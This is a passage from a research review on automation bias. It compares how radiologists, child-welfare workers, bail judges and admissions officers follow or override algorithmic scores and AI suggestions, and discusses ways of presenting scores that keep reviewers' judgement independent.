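The two figures aren't quite comparable. The 61 switches are errors the AI caused, since the radiologists had just given the right answer, but the 65 cases may include some that a radiologist would have got wrong without the AI. The AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

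### Advice that matches a stereotype

People may also follow a machine's advice only when it matches what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) call this selective adherence. They write that public officials adopt algorithmic advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the group of the person concerned.

An average can hide selective adherence. Suppose software wrongly recommends investigating 100 people from a group that officers consider dishonest, and 100 other people. Without the advice, the officers would have investigated 20 people in each group. With it, they investigate 40 in the first group and still 20 in the second. The wrong advice has raised the error rate by 20 points for the first group and not at all for the second, but the overall increase is 10 points, which looks like mild automation bias.

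Automation bias also has a different cause. It depends on the advice coming from a machine, while a prejudiced officer might accept the same advice just as readily from a colleague. A researcher can test this by telling some officers that the advice came from a human expert. If those officers follow it just as selectively, replacing the software with a person won't help.

### Suggested categories and experienced radiologists

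*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience makes radiologists less likely to follow a wrong label. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard classes for findings in breast images, which help doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

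RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Experience | Radiologists | AI's category was right | AI's category was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to choose the right category, though they still chose a wrong one more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category.

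The study became a standard reference for automation bias, but it doesn't measure the bias in the strict sense, because it compares wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. Suppose the most experienced radiologists would have chosen correctly 70% of the time on their own. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and right ones would have raised it by about 12. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists could likewise include a large benefit from right advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the studies showing harm from reliance don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

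The evidence on whether experience reduces automation bias is mixed. In the Milan experiment, the two least experienced radiologists followed the AI's altered category in 25 of 60 cases when they saw it first, compared with 18 of 60 for the two most experienced. With only two people in each group, one cautious radiologist could account for the difference. In a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

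### Cancers the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with and without AI, a comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacks. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial AI software, which marked any area it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

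The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong in almost half of them. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about 26 cancers and 6 healthy women.

When the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (10 of the 14 cancers caught) to 39% with it (5 or 6 caught). When the software had raised a false alarm, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI (3 of the 14 healthy women cleared) to 39% with it (5 or 6 cleared).

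The next table compares these results, restated as error rates, with those of two experiments described earlier. It includes only cases where the machine was wrong. The Rhode Island figures come from the session in which the AI's result stayed in the patient's file and no box marked the suspicious area.

| Reviewers | Error | Without the machine | With its wrong output | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
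| Skitka's students | Missed event | 3% | 41% | +38 |
| Rhode Island radiologists | Missed cancer | 3% | 33% | +30 |
| Rhode Island radiologists | Unneeded scan | 51% | 86% | +35 |
| British screening readers | Missed cancer | 29% | 61% | +32 |
| British screening readers | False alarm | 79% | 61% | −18 |

The last row goes against the rest, because readers recalled fewer healthy women when the machine marked something. If they had simply shifted towards the machine's answer, they would have recalled more.

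One possible reason is that the marks came with scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software had placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read the mammogram without AI, but only two did when they read it with AI. A score of 10% may reassure a reader who had independently found the area suspicious. The Rhode Island radiologists saw only the word "Abnormal", with no indication that the suspicion might be weak.

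The readers may also have become stricter in general, since they flagged less in both groups of cases. They always read without AI first, so practice or familiarity with the images could have changed their standard the second time. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding that the readers' gaze changed only where the software was wrong. A general change between the two rounds should have affected their gaze in the other cases too.

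### What the asymmetry means for the low category

An unmarked area is like a claim in the low category, because in both cases the software has in effect reported finding nothing. The British results suggest that experienced readers can reject a false alarm but are much less able to make up for a miss. They can examine a marked area and dismiss it, but they have to find whatever the software missed without a prompt.

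In the thousand-claim example, the low category contains 8 true cases that the algorithm missed. If reviewers' sensitivity for these cases fell from 71% to 39%, they would catch about 3 of the 8 instead of about 6. The algorithm's output would make reviewers less effective on the cases an agency might count on them to catch.

A sensible reader would also want somewhat more evidence before suspecting cancer in an unmarked image, because cancer is normally rarer among those images. But if the software left every cancer it missed unmarked, 14 of the 20 unmarked cases in this test were cancers (70%), compared with 26 of the 40 marked ones (65%). In that case, the marks didn't help identify which women had cancer, and the readers would have done best to ignore them. If they expected the software to work as well as it does in a clinic, though, their mistake was reasonable.

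The 32-point fall is therefore a poor estimate of the harm in ordinary screening, where the software misses far fewer cancers relative to those it finds. Trusting it does less harm there, and it marks some cancers that readers would have overlooked. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) argues that experiments with many added cancers are best suited to comparing ways of working, and that their error rates shouldn't be read as rates for a real programme.

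The study is also very small. Each median comes from ten people reading 14 images, all with one company's software, which they had used only briefly. The study included only six healthy cases in which the software correctly flagged nothing, so it provides little evidence of how much time or worry a correct "nothing found" saves. Pesapane's commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, discusses it alongside another study that Radiology published a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

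One response is to lower the software's cut-off so that it misses fewer cancers. The researchers favour this, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms, but they warn against adding many more marks. AuntMinnie reports median reading times of 25 seconds for images with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### Whether people stop checking

A person who follows a wrong instruction from a machine may not have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and decided that the machine was more reliable. Skitka tested these explanations by giving students written scenarios in which they couldn't overlook the evidence. In one, 70 students imagined they were flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down.

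They chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they hadn't checked the gauges. The evidence is indirect, because people who read about a conflict at leisure may behave differently from people who face one while steering.

Two further scenarios showed that people also prefer action to inaction. When 61 students imagined running a nuclear plant and only the computer or only the gauges indicated a shutdown, they tended to follow whichever one did. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions were always to do something, while the gauges usually implied that students should do nothing. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect an urge to act instead of deference to a machine.

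Professional pilots have made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which a computer falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough reason to do so. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Reviewers' own reports of whether they checked the evidence are therefore unreliable.

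Eye tracking avoids this problem. When the British readers looked at cancers the software had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without AI. That is less than one point fewer in 25 seconds, a small change compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers they had caught without AI. Taib and colleagues report that readers looked at each point for less time when the software raised false alarms, though Pesapane's commentary attributes the shorter looks to the missed cancers.

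So reduced searching may explain only part of the fall. Some readers may have looked at the cancer without taking it in, which automation researchers call "looking but not seeing". Others may have noticed it and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it.

Searching less isn't always harmful, and it helps when the software points to the right place. Hall (2025) reports on an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they spent longer looking at suspicious areas and were slightly more accurate overall. According to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, they also covered less of the breast.

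### Effort, trust and shared responsibility

Disagreeing with a machine often takes more work than agreeing with it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people who checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they said a figure was wrong engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong figures. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Reviewers who must write a reason for every override face similar extra work, though most have more at stake than a paid online worker.

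The evidence on workload in general is less clear. In some experiments, people anchored more on an AI's output when they were short of time. But Skitka's students didn't find the task any easier with the aid, and they steered no better. If they had stopped watching the gauges to save effort for the joystick, their steering should have improved.

Trust seems to matter, even when people don't believe that a machine is infallible. Skitka's students relied heavily on an aid that they thought announced about 81% of events, although it really announced 94%. The more they believed that it made them accurate, the more errors of omission and commission they made (correlations of 0.44 and 0.59). They answered these questions after the task, so some may have rated the aid highly because they had relied on it.

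Beck and colleagues avoided that problem by asking about attitudes to AI a week before the task. These attitudes predicted performance better than age or other personal characteristics did. People sceptical of AI found more of its errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures.

A reviewer may change her answer to match an AI's because she defers to it or because it shows her something she missed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. When they had changed the category, some said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. When they had changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. An AI can therefore make a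 reviewer more confident in a wrong answer without changing her decision.

People may also check less because they feel that the machine shares responsibility for the result. In Skitka's experiment, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, the highest she found. This feeling differs from the fear of blame that may have influenced Kentucky's judges, since nobody was going to hold the students liable.

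A second person might make errors more likely if sharing responsibility makes people careless, but two people also have twice the chance of noticing an error. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no difference in either kind of error. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more.

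Telling people they are accountable doesn't reliably change their behaviour. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, those pilots did no better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

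Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that excessive trust is the only cause of errors that arise in several ways. A radiologist who misses a cancer the software hadn't marked may have stopped searching early, looked at the cancer without recognising it, or judged it harmless because it was unmarked. Training her to trust the software less could help with the first and third errors, but not with the failure to recognise a cancer.

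## When reviewers depart from the category

The experiments on automation bias show that a machine's wrong output can mislead even experienced people. Studies of working offices, however, often find that some professionals hardly respond to a score, and that others use it but disregard it in many of the cases where it is wrong.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Ideally, a researcher would measure how much a score sways reviewers by randomly showing them a higher score for some cases and a lower score for others. In a real office, that would mean giving some people a score the researcher knows is too low. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a selective American university. They built two models that were equally accurate overall but could score the same applicant differently, then randomly chose which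 model's score the admissions officers saw.

Both models estimated an applicant's chance of admission from school records, essays, activities and background, but not from SAT or ACT scores, which applicants no longer had to submit. One model was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from an earlier year, the first model scored the admitted one higher 87% of the time and the second 88%. Officers saw a number from 1 to 10 and didn't know which model had produced it. The university set no cut-off and treated the number as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention.

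The experiment covered 19,545 applications in 2022. The models gave 14,305 of the applicants (73.2%) two different scores, about two steps apart on average. If officers followed the score, they should have admitted more of the applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in points (standard error) |
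|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model scored them higher | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Second model scored them higher | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| All | 14,305 | about 4.4% | about 4.0% | 0.42 (0.33) |

Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.42 points about one time in five. Lee and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that the score influenced decisions.

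### How firm the null result is

The 95% interval around the estimate of 0.42 points runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, which is wide relative to the admission rate. Officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would raise admissions by about a quarter. At 4%, the university would admit about 565 of the 14,305. If it had unlimited places and officers saw everyone's higher score instead, the best estimate is 60 more admissions, with an interval from about 30 fewer to 150 more.

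The researchers also looked at whether the effect grew with the distance between an applicant's two scores, as it should if officers followed the score. They report no consistent pattern, but their table contains a sign error. For applicants whom the first model scored higher, the table subtracts the admission rate with the higher score from the rate with the lower score, which reverses the sign of each difference. The admission rates in the same table give these corrected figures.

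| Steps between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score, in points | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

Where the scores were two to six steps apart, officers admitted about 4.2% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 3.1% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 1.1 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.4, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance in a planned comparison. But this comparison is only suggestive, because the one-step gaps were excluded after the results were known. The effect also varies oddly with the size of the gap, nearly vanishing at four steps and reversing at five.

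The experiment therefore shows that officers didn't simply follow the score, but it doesn't rule out that the score influenced them. Lee and colleagues point out that a small effect could have two explanations. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. If the second explanation is right, officers might respond strongly if the university started to label applicants "recommended" and "not recommended".

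Every applicant in the experiment had a score, so the comparison can't show what changed when the university introduced scores. If officers opened high-scoring applications first, for example, that would have affected applicants under both models.

### What caseworkers say about scores

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers discussing the scores in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle.

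It can be sensible for caseworkers to rely on extreme scores and disregard the rest. If families with a middling score are about as likely to come to harm as the average reported family, the score gives a caseworker no reason to change her estimate of the risk. An extreme score indicates a risk far above or below average. But disregarding all other scores loses some information, because a family just below "extremely high" may still be at well above average risk.

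When a score conflicted with their own view, caseworkers explained the conflict away by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors and did not account for context. They were therefore unlikely to change a decision to match the score. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool, so the caseworkers were objecting only to particular scores.

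The objections are often true of such tools in general. A score built mostly from past records doesn't reflect what has changed since. But a caseworker can make the same objection to a score that is right, and someone with a ready explanation for every disagreement could justify a mistaken decision as easily as a sound one. Transcripts also record only what people say, and a caseworker might dismiss a score aloud but still ask an extra question because of it. That would fit the results of Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado.

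### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Whether reviewers notice a wrong score is hard to test in a real office, because nobody would deliberately give a child-protection worker false information about a family. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the hotline workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate saw some wrong scores by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that these workers were less likely to go along with the tool when its score was wrong.

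A longer version of the study, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, describes how the tool works. Since August 2016 it has given each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the child with the highest predicted risk of removal from home or of another report. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the tool also flags the report, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. A fault in the system sometimes returned zeros instead of facts from a family's records, and the tool used the zeros to calculate the score.

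The workers did use the tool. The researchers compared 12,680 reports from before its introduction with 10,946 from afterwards, excluding those the law requires the county to investigate. Workers sent 77% of high-risk reports for investigation after the tool was introduced, up from 65%, and 49% of other reports, down from 61%. A report counts as high-risk here if it should have had a flag, whether or not one appeared.

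Workers investigated high-risk reports about equally often whether the flag was shown or the fault had removed it. Reports whose scores were too low were more likely to be investigated than correctly scored reports with the same true score. These reports also led to services for the family more often, so the workers had good reason to be concerned.

The evidence on wrongly flagged reports is weaker and less reassuring. Workers investigated these reports more often than similar unflagged ones, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. Both differences are uncertain because only 41 reports were wrongly flagged, but they are consistent with automation bias when a flag takes effort to override.

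The fault didn't affect families at random, which limits what the comparison can prove. A family whose records came back as zeros may have differed from other families with the same true score, and workers may have responded to that difference. Most of the errors were also small, with only about a tenth of the scores off by more than 5 points, so a high-risk family's displayed score was usually still fairly high. The study shows that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it provides little evidence about how they would handle a score of 2 for a child in serious danger.

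Fogliato and colleagues think the workers caught errors partly because they had information besides the score. They had heard the call, and they could see the correct history in the county's records even when the score was wrong.

### The racial gap with and without reviewers

Reviewers who depart from a score can also change how the tool affects different groups. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of the Allegheny tool by Cheng and co-workers, which found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if the algorithm alone had made the decisions. The workers' decisions narrowed the gap to 9%.

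Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison that also includes the workers' decisions before the tool existed. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which the county investigated the same total number of reports but chose those with the highest scores.

| Reports investigated | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Highest scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
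| Other reports | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Gap in points | 9 | 9 | 15 |

The workers' gap was 9 points both before and after the tool, so they prevented the increase that full automation would have caused but didn't reduce the existing gap.

Workers responded to a higher score in about the same way whatever the child's race, and the smaller gap came from the other facts they considered. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because the figures don't include how many children in each group needed an investigation.

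Discretion can also widen a racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues note that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### A randomised trial of bail recommendations

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment by giving its output to the judge in a random half of cases. The tool rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new offence or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. An early analysis by Imai and co-workers, which Lee and colleagues cite, found that the tool had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

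In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which removed about one in six disagreements.

The researchers then asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes when she saw the recommendation. They counted it as a mistake if she released someone who then committed a new offence, or if she set cash bail for someone who would not have committed one if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, because the judge didn't release that person.

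Random assignment lets researchers measure the tool's effect without knowing how many defendants would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose the number is 75 of every 100. Because cases are assigned at random, it should be about the same with and without the tool. If the judge releases 60 of the 75 without the tool and 58 with it, she has demanded cash bail from two more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The 75 cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's count from the other's.

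Seeing the recommendation made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy on this measure. She agreed with the tool slightly more often, but the decisions that the recommendation changed seem to have been wrong about as often as right.

Following the recommendation every time would have meant demanding cash bail from more harmless people. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge alone is preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new offence. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and they may not apply to judges elsewhere.

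### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts show that a recommendation can matter at the cut-off and still have a limited effect. In 2002 the state introduced a checklist for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who faced jail or prison. It set the cut-off so that the lowest-scoring quarter would get a recommendation for an alternative, such as probation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the cut-off for being recommended an alternative sentence. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all the people with the recommendation received an alternative sentence.

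Virginia judges could ignore the checklist's recommendation without having to justify it. The state's sentencing guidelines give a range for each case, and a judge who goes outside it must explain why in writing. The checklist only added a lighter option to the range, so a judge who sent a low-risk person to jail was still within the guidelines. Many sentences also come from plea agreements, so prosecutors made some of these choices.

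Judges also weighed age differently from the checklist. Young people reoffend more often, so they got higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the checklist was introduced, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Calling these departures errors would assume that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence.

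Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the overall use of jail and prison stayed the same. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, which the researchers take as a sign that judges didn't find them useful. The scores may not have offered much, since even under ideal conditions the researchers' own predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, though they still sorted many people into higher and lower risk.

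A second checklist, for sexual offences, raised the upper limit of the guideline range for anyone who scored above a cut-off, so it could permit longer sentences but not shorter ones. People just above a cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. But sentences for rape fell overall after the tool arrived, which nobody had intended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected lenient judges from blame, as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky. Many judges told them in interviews that a judge suffers more for a mistaken release than for a needless prison term. If this explanation is right, judges used the tool to justify shorter sentences, though its designers meant it to permit longer ones.

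### Whether overrides improve decisions

Reviewers who override an algorithm may improve on its decisions or make more errors than it would. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests which is true of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, and they often overrode the recommendation in both directions. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so it makes sense to evaluate their decisions on that risk alone.

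The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 12 such failures, her choices led to two more than the algorithm's. Being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm doesn't count against a judge, because both release the same number of people.

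To calculate the 12, the researchers needed to know what would have happened if the judge had released the low-scoring people she detained. They relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random. Among defendants below a given score, some judges release most and others release nearly all. The more of these defendants a judge releases, the closer her failure rate is to the rate for the whole group, so the researchers extended this trend to estimate the failure rate if a judge released everyone.

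On average, the judges' choices raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar observable characteristics, and they had similar experience and political affiliations. But the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, none of which the algorithm considered, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also had a stronger tendency to become harsher after another defendant was arrested for a violent crime, and becoming harsher did not detectably improve results.

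An override rate is therefore no better than an agreement rate as a measure of reviewers' skill. Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode more often made worse hires, but among the bail judges, two people with the same override rate can have opposite effects.

This result seems to contradict the Wisconsin trial, where the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, but the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to the judge's, so they compare only how well each ranks people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the recommendations as given, including their strictness. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still recommend cash bail for too many of them because its cut-off is too low. The tools and the judges also differed, so this may not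 explain the whole contradiction.

The Allegheny workers did better than most of these bail judges, perhaps because they were correcting a score that had missed facts they could look up. The bail judges were mostly second-guessing a score that worked as its designers intended, and to improve on such a score, a reviewer needs relevant information that it doesn't already reflect.

### Why field and laboratory results differ

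Part of the contrast between these studies and the experiments on automation bias comes from which cases they include. The experiments concentrate on cases the machine gets wrong, which made up almost half the cases in the British mammography study. A field study usually averages over all cases, including the majority in which the algorithm and the reviewer would have agreed anyway.

A large effect in the laboratory can therefore disappear in the field average. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 5% of cases, and its wrong output makes reviewers err in 30 more of every 100 such cases, about as much as in the mammography study. That adds 1.5 errors per 100 cases overall. If correct output prevents 2 errors in every 100 cases the algorithm gets right, it removes 1.9 errors per 100 cases overall. Total errors then fall by only 0.4 per 100 cases. Few field studies could distinguish that change from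 zero, even though the reviewers depend heavily on the algorithm.

This arithmetic can explain why a trial like the one in Wisconsin shows no change in accuracy. It explains the admissions result less well, because Lee and colleagues measured whether the score affected decisions at all and included only applicants with two different scores.

Field experiments can also understate a tool's influence when the same person works both with and without it. A judge who sees risk scores in half her cases may learn which facts raise them and start to weigh those facts more heavily in the other half. Her decisions in the two halves would then look alike, even though the tool had changed both. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this didn't happen, and considered only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible. Comparing Allegheny before and after the tool was introduced avoids this problem, but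 other changes over the same years could have affected the results. The Allegheny researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and early 2016, which makes other changes a less likely explanation.

Expertise can't be the main explanation for the difference. The British mammogram readers misled by wrong output were experts too, and good and poor bail judges didn't differ in experience.

Reviewers' access to information beyond what the algorithm used fits the results better. Radiologists mostly see the same images as their software, but Allegheny's workers had the call and the family's full record, and the admissions officers had recommendation letters that the models never saw. Such information helps only if reviewers have time to use it. The British readers typically spent under a minute on a mammogram. Fogliato and colleagues think that having time to inspect the records may have been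 important in Allegheny.

High stakes could push reviewers either way. A worker who could leave a child in danger has good reason to check a score, but fear of blame gives her a reason to follow it. Whether reviewers depart from the algorithm may therefore depend more on how hard it is to do so than on the stakes. The admissions officers faced no cut-off and did not have to justify anything, whereas immigration officers, who had to persuade a supervisor, almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Virginia's judges were free to ignore a recommendation, but it still changed about 6 decisions in 100 at the cut-off. The effect was about the same in Kentucky, where Albright studied judges who had to give a reason. The difficulty of overriding therefore can't be the only influence, though the two courts were deciding different things.

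The Allegheny result may also depend on when the workers learned their job. Many had trained before the tool existed and were used to reading the raw records. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards, who have always had a score on the screen, would catch the same errors.

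## Ways of presenting sorted cases that keep judgement independent

As experienced staff leave, an office will have more reviewers who have never worked without a score. The office can still control when a reviewer sees the score, what explanation or warning comes with it, and how the cases in her queue are mixed. Each of these choices either adds reading time or means that the reviewer ignores or never gets some useful information.

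### A verdict before the score

The most direct way to keep a score from shaping a reviewer's opinion is to hide the score until she has recorded her opinion. Researchers often do this in experiments. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, participants judge each loan application from eleven facts about it before getting any help from an AI. The researchers can then see whether the AI changed anyone's mind, and an office that kept its reviewers' first verdicts could do the same.

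Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how giving a verdict before seeing AI output affects decisions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. AI software estimated the likelihood of every finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave their verdicts first, then saw the output and could revise. A finding counted as present if at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

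| | AI shown at once | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The "clearer" findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Radiologists who gave a verdict first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in accuracy are small and uncertain. The 4-point gain when the AI was wrong has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

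Taken at face value, the figures support showing reviewers the AI's output immediately. Having reviewers record a verdict before seeing it raised accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. That would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on 6% of them.

On their second look, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 verdicts, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that these revisions raised the share of flagged findings they reported from 61% to 65%. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so they mostly rejected advice that would have helped them. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people find it tiring to reopen an analysis they have just finished.

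In the Milan mammography experiment, by contrast, radiologists switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in about a third of the altered cases. A first verdict therefore protects the final decision only if the reviewer sticks to it, though a reviewer who always does so gains nothing from the software.

The veterinary radiologists didn't take measurably longer when they gave a verdict first, though the study had too few people to rule out a delay of more than a minute per X-ray. They felt that the AI slowed them down, rating its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Giving a verdict first also protected their independence least for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of verdicts agreed with it if the radiologists saw the flag at once and 65% if they gave a verdict first. For less serious findings, the figures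 were 76% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

Fogliato and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments with lay participants, and those results also conflict. When participants gave a verdict first, one experiment found a slight gain in accuracy, one found no difference, and one found that people relied less on wrong advice.

### Disagreeing about the right cases

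An office could instead show the score from the start and help reviewers recognise when to reject it. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 100 of 1,000 loan applications. An officer who overrides it 60 times corrects 40 errors and adds 20 new ones, leaving 80. A colleague who overrides it 250 times corrects 90 errors but adds 160, leaving 170.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. They varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone. Evaluators were better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm if it contradicted itself. In a hypothetical case, it might recommend rejecting an applicant but list factors that mostly favoured her.

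In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview, Lu says that evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but chose better cases to disagree about. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Very frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The article's introduction describes the study more broadly, as one in which loan officers were encouraged to evaluate the AI critically.

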